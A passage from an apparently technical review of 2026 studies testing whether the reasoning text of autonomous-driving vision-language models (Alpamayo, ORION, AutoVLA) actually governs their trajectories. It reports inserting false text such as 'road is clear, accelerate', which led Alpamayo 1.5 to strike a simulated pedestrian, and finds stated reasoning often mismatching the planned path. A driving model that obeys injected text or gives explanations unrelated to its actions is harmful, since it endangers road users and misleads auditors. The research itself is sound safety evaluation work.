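| Inserted text | Alpamayo R1, planned distance over 2 s | Alpamayo 1.5, planned distance over 2 s | Alpamayo 1.5, distance driven after 5.9 s |
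|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate, clear road | +0.05 m | +0.08 m | +0.2 m |
| Stop for the pedestrian | −0.04 m | −0.35 m | −14.9 m |
| Stop for the car | −0.07 m | −0.39 m | −20.1 m |

Both models responded in the right direction, and the 1.5 model responded strongly to the orders to stop. With the text about a car, it ended up 20.1 metres behind its ordinary run, about a third of the route's length. The order to accelerate had no clear effect in closed loop.

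The effect of the braking texts builds up over time. A plan that is 0.39 metres shorter after two seconds corresponds to extra braking of about 0.2 metres per second squared. If the car had kept that up for 5.9 seconds, it would have been 3.4 metres behind, but it was 20 metres behind. Probably each new plan starts from a slower car whose recent path already shows braking, and the planner continues the trend. Some of the 20 metres would then come from the reliance on recent motion that Song and colleagues found, and the text would only have started the slowing.

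On the suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials while generating text about speed bumps and animals that were not there. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted the text about a clear road, it finished the route in all four trials.

Unfortunately, VLADriveBench does not report results for a shuffled version of any Alpamayo text, the test that exposed the problem with ORION. The case for Alpamayo 1.5 rests on "accelerate" and "stop" having opposite effects in sentences of similar length. This is good evidence that the action depends on the manoeuvre named in the text, but not that it depends on the stated reason. Both braking texts start with "Stop", and the car might have slowed just as much for "Stop for the lamp post".

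Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two Alpamayo models to the reinforcement learning that 1.5 received, but 1.5's newer backbone and additional training data could also explain it.

A larger caveat for both models is that NVIDIA trained them on real roads, but licensing restrictions kept Nguyen and colleagues from testing them on such data. The models may process CARLA's artificial images poorly and rely on the text more than they would on real roads. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the sizes of the effects as upper limits. They expect the effects to have the same direction elsewhere, which seems likely for 1.5, though the text might add very little when the model processes the images well. In October, Manalu and colleagues tested both models on recordings of real driving. ORION doesn't have this mismatch between training and test images, since its training data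 came from CARLA.

### "The road is clear" with an obstacle ahead

On an empty street, the text competes with the fewest other influences on the car's driving. In another test, Nguyen and colleagues put a real obstacle in front of Alpamayo 1.5 and told it at every step that the road was clear and it should accelerate. Without that text, the model stopped every time.

The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials when the pedestrian was near the kerb, and in three of four when the pedestrian was in the middle of the lane. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

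Nguyen and colleagues conclude that text can override braking for obstacles that stand out less in the image, but not for dominant ones. Each obstacle condition had only four trials, and the two pedestrian positions differed by a single crash. There is stronger evidence for a difference between pedestrians and the car. If the kind of obstacle made no difference, all seven crashes would have fallen among the eight pedestrian trials only about 1% of the time. It is less certain that visibility is the reason, because a stopped car differs from a pedestrian in more than size, and the training data may contain many more examples of braking behind cars.

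Someone who had tested Alpamayo 1.5 only behind stopped cars would have wrongly concluded that it ignores its text.

### Dependence against robustness

Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off. When the text controls the action, as in Alpamayo 1.5, it is informative about the driving, but a wrong sentence can cause a crash. Wrong sentences are harmless if the text doesn't affect the action, but then the text doesn't explain the driving.

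The more often a model's text is wrong, the more its driving would suffer from depending on it. ORION's text was often wrong. With a pedestrian in its lane, it mentioned things that weren't there in 50 to 72% of cases, compared with 17 to 21% for the Alpamayo models. When it mentioned a nearby red light, it got the colour right only 54% of the time. Its answers contradicted each other in 14.3% of 126 texts that Nguyen and colleagues checked by hand, compared with less than 0.2% for Alpamayo. If ORION's driving had followed its text, it would presumably have driven much worse.

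However, ORION has the drawbacks of both designs, so it doesn't belong at the robust end of the trade-off. Its plan could change with the length or vocabulary of a false sentence, though not with its meaning. A text ORION had written itself, recommending steady speed, cut its average speed by a sixth.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest two solutions. One is to limit the text's effect on driving in safety-critical situations. For example, a designer might let the text trigger braking but never cancel it. This would have protected the pedestrians, but it would not have helped on the suburban road, where the text gave reasons to stop that did not exist.

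The other is to catch errors in the text before they reach the planner. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes TRUST, which flags wrong reasoning in Alpamayo 1.5 and steers the model towards a better version. The share of correct texts rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and the car's average distance from the reference path in closed loop fell by about 5%. This modest improvement is consistent with the finding that this model's text affects its driving. TRUST recognised 86.4% of the wrong texts. About a quarter of the texts were wrong to begin with, so roughly three in every hundred would be undetected errors.

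*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking the text against the trajectory while the car drives. This check could catch a car that turns left after announcing a right turn. It would not have flagged Alpamayo 1.5 driving into a pedestrian with the text "road is clear, accelerate", because the text and the trajectory agreed. Checking for agreement becomes less useful for finding errors in the text as a model's actions follow its text more closely.

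## Editing the text and removing the named object: the October 2026 study

Nguyen and colleagues had to test the Alpamayo models on a simulator's artificial images. In October 2026, Manalu and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested both models, along with ORION and AutoVLA, on recordings of real driving. They edited the models' reasoning text, erased the objects it named from the camera images, and checked whether the unedited text and the trajectory indicated the same side. Changing the decision in the text moved Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory further than any other model's, but only about a fifth as far as blanking its cameras did. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the text is weakly coupled to the driving.

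All the tests were open-loop. ORION and AutoVLA planned for 799 DriveLM scenes. AutoVLA and the Alpamayo models planned for 349 events from PhysicalAI-AV, NVIDIA's collection of real drives. Some other models had no scene-specific text to edit. Impromptu VLA, for example, fills in a fixed planning template.

### AutoVLA's action tokens

AutoVLA, from the University of California, Los Angeles, generates its reasoning and its trajectory as one sequence of tokens, with no separate planner. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (*AutoVLA*, 2025) added 2,048 action tokens to the vocabulary of a general-purpose vision-language model. Each token represents half a second of movement as a distance forward, a distance sideways and a change of heading. They took the movements from recordings of real vehicles and kept only those that differ from each other by at least 5 centimetres.

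The model outputs ten of these tokens for a five-second trajectory, and each movement starts where the last one ended. Suppose the first two tokens both mean "4 metres forward, 0.2 metres left, turn 5 degrees left". After the first, the car is 4 metres ahead and 0.2 to the left. The second movement follows the new heading, so it takes the car to about 8 metres ahead and 0.7 to the left, now pointing 10 degrees left. With $o$ for the observation, $z$ for the text and $a_k$ for the $k$-th action token,

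$$\pi(a \mid z, o) = \prod_{k=1}^{10} \pi(a_k \mid a_1, \dots, a_{k-1}, z, o).$$

Every action token can depend on the text, the images, the car's speed and acceleration, and a driving instruction such as "Turn Left".

Earlier work already gave some reason to doubt that the text matters much. On nuScenes, Zhou and colleagues measured an average error of 0.70 metres for a version of their model trained with reasoning and 0.71 metres for one trained without it. They suggest that many of these drives are too simple to need reasoning. The larger model that wrote the reasoning labels was also given the driver's actual manoeuvre as a hint, so the labels were rationalisations.

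Researchers also disagree about whether action tokens are the best way to output a trajectory. Zhou and colleagues found them better than waypoints written as numbers, while *AutoVLA-D* (2026), from another team, reports that they are worse as a final output but useful as a first draft.

### Five edits and a paraphrase

Manalu and colleagues took the text a model had written, changed it in one of five ways, and had the model plan again with the same images, ego state and random seed.

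| Edit | Original text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Resume speed, as the toll-gate signal has turned green | Nothing |
| Filler | Keep lane, as nothing needs attention | Full stops and line breaks, with the same number of tokens |
| Rewrite | Nudge left, as a stopped truck blocks the right side | Nudge right, as a stopped truck blocks the left side |
| Negation | Stop for the pedestrian in the crosswalk | The way is clear, so carry on at the current speed |
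| Swap | Slow down for speed bumps | Accelerate to keep the distance to the car in front (taken from another scene) |

The last three edits change the decision. The language model Llama 3.1 produces the rewrites, while negations follow a fixed template. A second language model, from the Qwen family, labels the speed and steering decisions in each text so the researchers can check that a rewrite or negation changed the decision.

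A model might also react to new wording that means the same thing. To measure this, Llama also paraphrases each original text, and Manalu and colleagues subtract the paraphrase's effect from the effect of the edit:

$$\Delta_{\text{edit}} = \mathrm{ADE}(a_{\text{edit}}, a_{\text{own}}) - \mathrm{ADE}(a_{\text{paraphrase}}, a_{\text{own}}).$$

Here $a_{\text{own}}$ is the trajectory the model plans with its own text. If an edit moves the trajectory by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect is 0.6 metres. If the model reacts to any change of wording, the two distances will be about equal and the effect will be close to zero. The effect is negative if the paraphrase moves the trajectory further than the edit does. The June tests of Alpamayo did not include this paraphrase control.

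The subtraction works best for rewrites, because Llama wrote both the rewrite and the paraphrase, and they are probably similar in length and style. A paraphrase is a poorer match for a row of full stops, or for a template sentence that may be twice as long as the original.

ADE has no direction, so a positive effect shows that the meaning of the text made some difference, but not that the car did what the text said.

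### Which edits moved the trajectory

The table gives the average effect of each edit in metres, minus the effect of the paraphrase. The last column shows how far the trajectory moved when the model's cameras were blank.

| Model and data | Deletion | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negation | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
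| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Some models respond to their cameras more than others, so Manalu and colleagues express each effect as a share of the model's response to blank cameras. In Alpamayo 1.5, the share is $0.639 / 3.28 \approx 0.19$, or 19%, for a rewrite, 14% for a swap and 18% for a negation. All three changes to the decision had a clear effect on this model, which is good evidence that it responds to what its text means.

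AutoVLA and ORION show the opposite pattern. On average, deletion and filler moved their trajectories by about 16% of the camera response, while the three changes of decision moved them by only about 3%. For ORION, a rewritten decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Manalu and colleagues infer that these two models depend on having some text in the usual place, but that the decision it contains has little effect on them.

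That is probably right for ORION, but the comparison is not entirely fair, because the edits replace different amounts of text. Alpamayo's text is a single sentence, so every edit replaces all of it. AutoVLA and ORION write much more. In AutoVLA, the three changes of decision affect only the block that justifies the action, leaving the descriptions of the scene and its important objects. In ORION, they affect the justification that follows the recommended action, so the recommendation apparently stays. A text could then recommend keeping speed but justify stopping, and a planner unaffected by the justification could still be responding to the meaning of the text. Deletion and filler presumably replace much more, and they also give the model an input that was absent from its training. When AutoVLA was trained to plan without reasoning, a short fixed sentence replaced the reasoning, not a gap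 or a row of full stops. Manalu and colleagues don't discuss these differences, which follow from their description of the edits and from AutoVLA's training.

Rewriting the decision also moved AutoVLA's trajectory, by 0.261 metres on PhysicalAI-AV. That is 10% of the model's camera response and more than half the effect on Alpamayo R1.

The results for Alpamayo R1 are harder to interpret. It responded to rewrites three quarters as strongly as Alpamayo 1.5 did, but hardly at all to swaps and negations. If it followed the decision in the text, all three kinds of edit should have had similar effects, unless the rewrites changed the decision more drastically. Manalu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to reinforcement learning and state that nothing else separates them, but Alpamayo 1.5 also has a newer backbone.

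#### Deleting the text and changing it are different tests

Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text had practically no more effect than paraphrasing it, but changing the decision in the same text moved the trajectory by more than half a metre. These results are compatible because a model's own text usually fits the scene, so without it the model can get the same information from the images. A changed decision contradicts the images, and the planner then has to give some weight to each.

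In older studies, SimLingo drove about equally well with and without commentary, and the DriveMind models planned equally well whether or not they had learned to write reasoning. Alpamayo 1.5 shows that these results don't rule out a trajectory that depends on the text whenever there is text. A false sentence could therefore impair driving even in a model that drives equally well without text.

### Whether 0.639 metres is a small effect

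Manalu and colleagues call the effects small relative to the effect of blanking the cameras. Blanking the cameras is a useful reference for comparing models, but it doesn't show how far a trajectory should have moved if the model had followed the new text, which depends on the manoeuvre.

Suppose Alpamayo 1.5 planned to drift 0.8 metres to the left at a steady rate over its 6.4-second trajectory, and the rewritten text calls for a nudge to the right instead. If the model followed the new text fully, it would plan the mirror image, and the gap between the two plans would grow evenly from zero to 1.6 metres, for an ADE of 0.8 metres. An effect of 0.639 metres would be about 80% of that.

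Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the text changes from keeping speed to stopping. If the new plan follows the text and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the car stops after five seconds, having travelled 25 metres. Under the original plan, it would have travelled 64 metres by the end of the planned period. The ADE between the two plans is about 13.5 metres, so 0.639 metres would be less than 5% of the change produced by fully following the new text.

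An average over many scenes could also hide a few drastic responses. If one edit in 20 produced such a stop and the rest did nothing, the mean effect would be about 0.68 metres, close to the reported figure. A passenger would care whether the model always responds slightly or occasionally responds completely. The figures fit either pattern, because Manalu and colleagues report averages for each kind of edit without separating speed from steering or showing how the responses were distributed.

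The change in the plan can also be compared with the model's ordinary error. NVIDIA reports an ADE of 1.11 metres for Alpamayo 1.5 on 937 difficult samples from the same collection, counting the best of six plans. A changed decision moved the plan by more than half that error, which is not negligible. But this comparison does not show whether the plan moved in the right direction either.

### Removing the object that the text names

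To test whether the object named in the text was the reason for the manoeuvre, which editing the text can't show, Manalu and colleagues erased the object from the images that AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models received on PhysicalAI-AV. They left out DriveLM because most of its scenes don't contain a single removable object that a model would name as the reason. They first identified the object from each model's text, so the erased object could differ between models for the same scene. Software then located the object and traced its outline through the video in every camera that showed it, and people corrected the outlines.

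The researchers compared three image-editing programs for filling the gap left by the removed object. Five people rated sample frames from 1 to 5 for realism, how completely the object had gone, and whether the rest of the picture was intact. ObjectClear averaged 4.61, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others, largely because it also removes shadows and reflections. The researchers then discarded scenes with leftover clues, such as the red glare of a removed car's brake lights. They made edited frames for 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA.

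Each model then wrote a new text and planned a new trajectory from the edited images. None of the new texts treated the removed object as still present. This is encouraging evidence that the text in these models responds to what the cameras show, particularly after the audits in which models answered questions about black images as readily as real ones.

The trajectory did not always match the manoeuvre in the new text. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of its lane. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues checked the outputs by hand but do not report how many such cases they found, so the example shows that this failure happens but not how often.

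They also do not report how often the original manoeuvre disappeared when its supposed cause was removed, which would be the most useful figure from this experiment. Even that figure would be hard to interpret, because the models still received the car's true recent motion. The human driver in the recording had seen the truck. If she had already begun to move right, the motion data included the start of that movement, and a planner could continue it with no truck in view. The DriveMind experiments showed how strongly a trajectory can follow recent motion even when the images and text conflict with it. A trajectory that stays the same after the truck is removed may therefore still depend indirectly on the truck, through the driver's response to it.

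### Stated direction and the side where the trajectory ends

In the last experiment, which involved no editing, Manalu and colleagues selected the scenes in which a model's text specified a move to the left or right. They then checked whether the planned trajectory ended to the left or right of the line the car started on.

| Model and data | Text and trajectory on the same side | Share | Gap between typical "left" and "right" endpoints |
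|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% | not reported |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.01 m |

The gap in the last column is the distance between the median sideways positions for "left" texts and "right" texts. ORION's output specified a side too rarely to give a result.

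The Alpamayo figures look very poor. A result of 46% over 155 scenes is well within the range of chance, since a coin toss would give about 50%. NVIDIA presents the text of these models as a way to make driving decisions auditable, but it would be of little use to an auditor if the word "left" gave no information about the car's direction of travel.

But the measure has a serious flaw when the manoeuvre is small and the road isn't perfectly straight. On a bend of radius $R$, a car that travels a distance $s$ along its lane ends up about

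$$y \approx \frac{s^2}{2R}$$

to the side of where it was originally pointing. At 10 metres per second, Alpamayo's 6.4-second trajectory covers 64 metres. On a right-hand bend with a radius of 200 metres, following the lane takes the car about 10.2 metres to the right. If the model writes "nudge left" and moves 0.6 metres to the left within its lane, the trajectory still ends 9.6 metres to the right, and the test counts a contradiction where there is none.

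Even a much gentler bend, with a radius of 3.4 kilometres, would shift the endpoint by 0.6 metres and cancel the whole nudge. Most drivers would call that road straight. Starting with the car pointed half a degree to the right of its lane would have the same effect. A car might also nudge left around a parked van and return to the middle of the lane before the 6.4 seconds are up, so the nudge wouldn't show in its endpoint.

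Manalu and colleagues exclude texts that say to go straight, but they do not report correcting for the curve of the road or setting a minimum sideways distance. The calculations above are an objection to their method and do not come from their paper.

The objection hardly affects AutoVLA. Its "left" and "right" endpoints on DriveLM are typically 7 metres apart, so many of these manoeuvres must be turns or lane changes, which a slight bend can't reverse. Alpamayo 1.5 specified a side in 155 of the 349 PhysicalAI-AV events, while AutoVLA did so in 74. Alpamayo 1.5 therefore probably reports many small nudges that AutoVLA doesn't mention, in which case the test compares AutoVLA's turns with Alpamayo 1.5's nudges.

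AutoVLA has a further advantage because it receives a driving instruction. If the instruction is "Turn Left", the model can write "left" and plan a left turn without either depending on the other. Manalu and colleagues derived the instructions for PhysicalAI-AV with the same procedure AutoVLA's developers used for nuScenes, but neither team describes it. Researchers who work with nuScenes commonly compute such instructions from where the human driver went next. If Manalu and colleagues did the same, AutoVLA received the correct direction in advance. Alpamayo R1 can't take such instructions, and Manalu and colleagues don't report giving Alpamayo 1.5 any. Rerunning AutoVLA with the instruction removed, or with "left" and "right" swapped, would show how much of its 93% comes from the instruction.

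AutoVLA's text does match what the car does, so a passenger can use it to predict which way the car will turn. But the match isn't evidence that the text controls the car. The edits suggest that it mostly doesn't, since changing the decision in the text had a much smaller effect than removing the text.

The measure probably doesn't explain all of Alpamayo's bad result. Bends should affect "left" and "right" texts about equally. If the model moved 0.6 metres to the stated side each time and stayed there, the median endpoints should still be roughly 1.2 metres apart, unless the bends were sharp and varied enough to hide the difference. The reported gap is 0.01 metres. This could be because the nudges end back in the middle of the lane, or because the model's sideways decisions don't affect its path. There are also definite contradictions, such as the erased-truck example and the collisions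 that dedarrow reported after Alpamayo 1 stated a nudge to the left but curved right.

Manalu and colleagues could have run a fairer test with the trajectories they already had. Their text edits produced two trajectories for the same scene, one planned with "nudge left" and the other with "nudge right". The road bends equally in both, so subtracting one endpoint from the other would cancel the bend and show which way the text had moved the car. Their published results include only the unsigned distance between the two.

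### How the October results fit with those of June

The two 2026 studies had consistent results for ORION. In June, shuffling its words had the same effect as leaving them in order, and text with an order to stop made it drive faster. In October, rewriting the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it, while using full stops in the text did have some effect. These results are unsurprising because ORION's planner never receives the written answers, and Gu and colleagues describe its language model as in effect an oversized feature extractor. The agreement is stronger evidence because the June tests used CARLA's artificial images and the October tests used photographs of real streets.

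Two of ORION's October results also look less puzzling given the June results. ORION is sensitive to the length of the text whatever the words mean, and deletion shortens the text, while a negation may change its length. ORION's response of 0.107 metres to negations, when rewrites had no effect, may be due to a change in length. Manalu and colleagues matched the length of the filler to the original, but they don't report doing the same for the negations.

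Nguyen and colleagues call Alpamayo 1.5's text strongly causal, while Manalu and colleagues list the model among those whose text is weakly coupled to their driving. The two conclusions sound contradictory, but the studies measured different things.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | CARLA, unfamiliar to the model | Recorded drives, familiar to the model |
| Road | Empty, except in the obstacle test | Ordinary traffic |
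| New text | Orders to stop or accelerate | Changed decisions about speed, steering or both |
| Measure | Distance ahead, longer or shorter | Distance between trajectories, in any direction |
| Headline comparison | 20 metres behind after 5.9 seconds of driving | 19% of the response to blank cameras |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the last row. The 20 metres accumulated over many plans in closed loop. The October figure comes from single plans, so it should be compared with June's single plans, in which an order to stop for a car shortened the trajectory by 0.39 metres after two seconds.

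The horizons still differ, but converting both figures into a steady change of speed makes them comparable. June's 0.39 metres corresponds to extra braking of about 0.2 metres per second squared. A car that brakes by an extra $b$ falls behind by $\tfrac{1}{2}bt^2$, which averages $bT^2/6$ over a horizon $T$, so for October $0.639 = b \times 6.4^2/6$ gives $b \approx 0.09$. The strongest order to stop in June thus had about twice the effect of the average rewrite in October. June's order to accelerate had a weaker effect still, at about 0.04 metres per second squared.

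The comparison is rough because some of the October edits concerned steering and the paraphrase control lowers the October figure. But it suggests that the two teams found effects of similar size in single plans and described them differently. A change in acceleration of 0.1 or 0.2 metres per second squared is small compared with the cameras' effect, but it can slow a car to a crawl if it recurs in every plan.

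The switch from simulator to recordings may explain the rest. Nguyen and colleagues had predicted smaller effects on familiar images, and the October figure is smaller than the effect of their orders to stop. The recordings also contain other traffic, so the images hold more information that could outweigh a false sentence. Images, traffic and text all changed between the two studies, so their effects can't be separated.

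The difference between speed and steering is a more likely source of real disagreement. The June study measured only movement along the road, and its agreement score ignores steering. The October study's worst results for Alpamayo 1.5 involve left and right. A model that slows when its text says to slow, but steers by the lane and its recent path, would produce both sets of results. Driving this way would make some sense, because the shape of the lane usually determines the steering but allows many reasonable speeds.

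This remains a conjecture. The October study sorted every text by its speed and steering decisions but did not report the effects separately, and the June study included no instructions to steer. The conjecture also fits poorly with the agreement reward NVIDIA developed for its research model, since that reward covered steering as well as speed. If Alpamayo 1.5 had received that reward and learned from it, its steering should follow its text more often than Alpamayo R1's does. The stated-direction test shows no such improvement, but it may be too crude to detect one.

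Existing tools would allow a better test. NVIDIA's model card reports closed-loop results for Alpamayo 1.5 on 910 scenarios from a version of PhysicalAI-AV made for its AlpaSim simulator. Inserting "nudge left" and "nudge right" at the same moment in some of these scenarios, and "slow down" and "keep speed" in others, would separate effects on steering from effects on speed on roads that resemble the model's training data. Each pair would need a paraphrase as a control, and the result would need to show the direction of any change as well as its size.

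## Training and design methods for commentary that governs the action, 2025–2026

In the intervention tests, the text only partly influenced the action, even in Alpamayo 1.5. Several teams have tried to strengthen that influence through training or design. In July 2026, Foutter and colleagues at Stanford and partner universities began by asking whether reinforcement learning had already improved Alpamayo's reasoning along with its driving.

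### Better trajectories without better reasoning

The researchers ran Alpamayo on 200 recorded scenes, using its weights from before and after reinforcement learning. For each scene, an annotator looked at the image and both texts, then noted whether the texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Separately, the researchers recorded which version planned a path closer to the human driver's, both sideways and along the road.

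Reinforcement learning reduced sideways error most reliably in scenes where it also improved the text. But it often reduced that error when the texts from before and after training were both wrong about the scene, and even when the annotator preferred the earlier text. When the two texts were of similar quality, error along the road fell by about the same amount whether or not the texts were grounded in the scene. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning quality and trajectory inconclusive.

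This is modest evidence. Splitting 200 scenes into six categories leaves some categories with few scenes, and a better trajectory doesn't always need better text. "Stop for the red light" fits a jerky stop ten metres short of the line as well as a smooth stop at it, so training can improve the stop without changing the text. The scenes where the text got worse and the trajectory got better are harder to explain this way. But nobody edited the text in this study, so it can't show whether the trajectory depended on the text.

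### A strict definition of a faithful model

Foutter and colleagues divide the reasoning text into a description of the scene ($z_1$), a justification of the manoeuvre ($z_2$) and a meta-action ($z_3$), such as "yield, keep lane". In a faithful model, as they define it, each step depends only on the one before:

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\,p(z_2 \mid z_1)\,p(z_3 \mid z_2)\,p(a \mid z_3).$$

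The observation $o$ appears only in the first factor, so the images can affect the action $a$ only through the text. If an experimenter replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car has to turn right, whatever the images show.

No useful driving model could meet this definition with labels as coarse as "set speed, keep lane". Foutter and colleagues' planner also receives the images when it generates waypoints, so the definition is an ideal for it rather than a description of how it works.

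Testing the definition takes interventions, which they consider impractical to use as a training objective. They check instead whether neighbouring parts of the output are consistent. If $R(u,v)$ is 1 when part $v$ is consistent with part $u$ and 0 otherwise, the whole output passes only if every checked pair does:

$$\mathcal{F} = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v).$$

Passing is not sufficient for faithfulness, since a model can pass every check while its action bypasses the text.

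According to their proof, a model that derives each step from the one before must pass the check, because it should never contradict itself. The proof assumes a perfect judge and that each step respects the ordinary meaning of the previous one. Without the second assumption, a decoder that always turned right when its text said "turn left" would depend completely on its text and still fail the check. So would a model that brakes for a signpost because its text calls the signpost a pedestrian. A failed check therefore shows that something is wrong with the text or its connection to the action, but it doesn't show that the text has no influence.

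### Pinocchio and its five checks

The critic that performs these checks is called Pinocchio. Suppose a pedestrian is on a crossing. The model describes her, writes that the car must come to a stop to let her pass, selects "yield, keep lane" and outputs 24 waypoints covering six seconds. Pinocchio checks five pairs:

- whether the scene description fits the image;
- whether the justification follows from the scene;
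- whether the meta-action follows from the justification;
- whether the waypoints carry out the meta-action;
- whether the waypoints carry out the justification.

The last pair skips a step because checking only adjacent steps could miss a contradiction. If the car only slowed from 10 to 7 metres per second, the waypoints might pass as "yield", but they would contradict the stated plan to stop.

To train the critic, Foutter and colleagues collected 40,000 outputs. A quarter were reference annotations and a quarter came from their own planner. In another quarter, they replaced one part with the same part from a different example. In the rest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, inserted a subtle contradiction. Gemini then labelled every pair in all 40,000 outputs. On a pilot set of 100 outputs, excluding ties, its labels matched the majority of four human annotators in 87%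 to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. Pinocchio, a much smaller model trained on these labels, reproduced them with 78% to 94% accuracy.

Its second check was the weakest. As defined, this check compares the justification with the scene description, but Gemini labeled the training examples under instructions to compare the justification with the image and ignore the description. The critic may therefore have learned a slightly different test.

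During reinforcement learning, the planner's reward is

$$r = -\mathrm{ADE} + \sum_{\text{5 pairs}} \log P(\text{consistent}) + r_{\text{format}},$$

where ADE is the planning error in metres and the last term rewards a complete answer. If the critic gives every pair a 90% chance of being consistent, the middle term is $5 \ln 0.9 \approx -0.5$. If one pair drops to 1%, the term falls to about −5.0. One clear contradiction thus costs as much as an extra 4.5 metres of planning error, and good marks elsewhere can't make up for it.

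### What the critic improved

Foutter and colleagues trained the planner on about 100,000 American scenes and tested it on about 20,000 German ones. For comparison, they trained one version on planning error alone and another on scores from a judge that rated how well its answer matched the reference, similar to the judge NVIDIA used for Alpamayo-R1. They used Gemini to grade the results.

| Share judged consistent | Planning error only | Reference judge | Pinocchio |
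|---|---|---|---|
| Scene description fits the image | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Justification fits the scene | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Meta-action fits the justification | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Waypoints fit the meta-action | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Waypoints fit the justification | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| Planning error, ADE | 4.17 m | 4.28 m | 4.32 m |

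The paper's headline gains of 4% and 18% come from the last line of percentages and are differences in percentage points, from 57.5% and 43.4% to 61.4%. On held-out American scenes, the lead over the reference judge was smaller, at 2.4 points. Nearly four in ten of the German outputs still contained at least one inconsistency.

Pinocchio's advantage comes from the two measures that compare text with waypoints, while the reference judge did better on grounding. NVIDIA also rewarded agreement directly, using simple rules, but none of the baselines did this. Pinocchio therefore beat a reward for resembling the reference, which doesn't show that a learned critic is better than NVIDIA's rules. Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and graded the test, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's particular way of grading.

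Two further baselines deserve more attention than they get in the paper, because they rewarded dependence rather than consistency. One rewarded the planner if its text made its own trajectory more probable:

$$r = \tanh\bigl(10\,[\log p(a \mid o, z) - \log p(a \mid o)]\bigr).$$

The other replaced the reasoning with text for a different manoeuvre and rewarded the planner if its trajectory then became less probable. The two planners scored 25.0% and 43.9% for passing all five checks, so neither method improved consistency much. But neither method rewarded consistency, and Foutter and colleagues don't report whether either planner came to depend more on its text. The formula above is also easy to satisfy. It gives 0.995 out of 1 once the text makes the whole trajectory 35% more probable, which is a small change for a sequence of 24 waypoints.

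### Painted hazards

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to matter most in rare situations. They took 66 of the German scenes and had Gemini add a hazard to each image, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle on the wrong side or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then compared each model's output before and after the change, and scored separately whether the text identified the hazard, whether the trajectory changed sensibly in response, and whether the text and trajectory matched.

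| Full marks for | Planning error only | Reference judge | Alpamayo 1.5 | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 16.7% | 9.1% | 16.9% | 18.2% |
| Trajectory | 24.2% | 21.2% | 15.4% | 31.8% |
| Both, fitting together | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 7.6% |

The 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo 1.5 in the paper's abstract is the ratio of 7.6% to 4.6%. These percentages represent about five scenes and three scenes, far too few to establish a difference.

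The middle row is more informative. The Pinocchio-trained planner's trajectory got full marks in 21 scenes, but its text got full marks in only 12. In at least nine scenes, the car reacted properly to a hazard that the text omitted or described badly. Some of those texts may have been vague rather than wrong. Still, this is what one would expect if the images often changed the plan without going through the text, which the strict definition forbids.

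### Labels from the planner that chose the motion

The reference texts for Pinocchio's planner were rationalisations, because Gemini wrote them with access to the driver's future path and was instructed not to mention it. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids such rationalisation by taking both the motion and the reasons from a program.

The team ran three rule-based planners in simulated scenes from nuPlan and recorded each planner's internal state as it worked: the rule in force, the manoeuvres it considered and rejected, and the one it selected. For each type of scene, they kept the record of the planner that drove best. A converter turned the record into text, and the team trained a general-purpose vision-language model with four billion parameters to write that text and then the planner's trajectory. These labels describe how the planner chose its manoeuvre,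 whereas SimLingo's commentary labels, which also came from a program, named only the object that limited the car's speed.

In one example, the car approaches a red light at 4.3 metres per second. The text gives the distance to the light at each half-second step, the distance the car needs to stop safely, and the braking that follows. At the start, the light is 11.6 metres away and the planner's target gap is 12.9 metres, so the car begins to brake gently.

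| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the light in the text (m) | 11.6 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Distance covered, by subtraction (m) | 0 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| Waypoint in the target trajectory (m) | 0 | 2.17 | 4.27 | 6.18 | 7.78 |

The text therefore contains the trajectory, since a reader or the model could work out the waypoints to within a few centimetres by subtraction. Gao and colleagues don't make this point, but it probably explains much of their result. With three cameras, the planning error over three seconds fell from 0.47 metres without reasoning to 0.26 with it, and with eight cameras from 0.54 to 0.26. Errors were nearly as low (0.28 and 0.27) with a shorter version of the text that had the same distances but less explanation.

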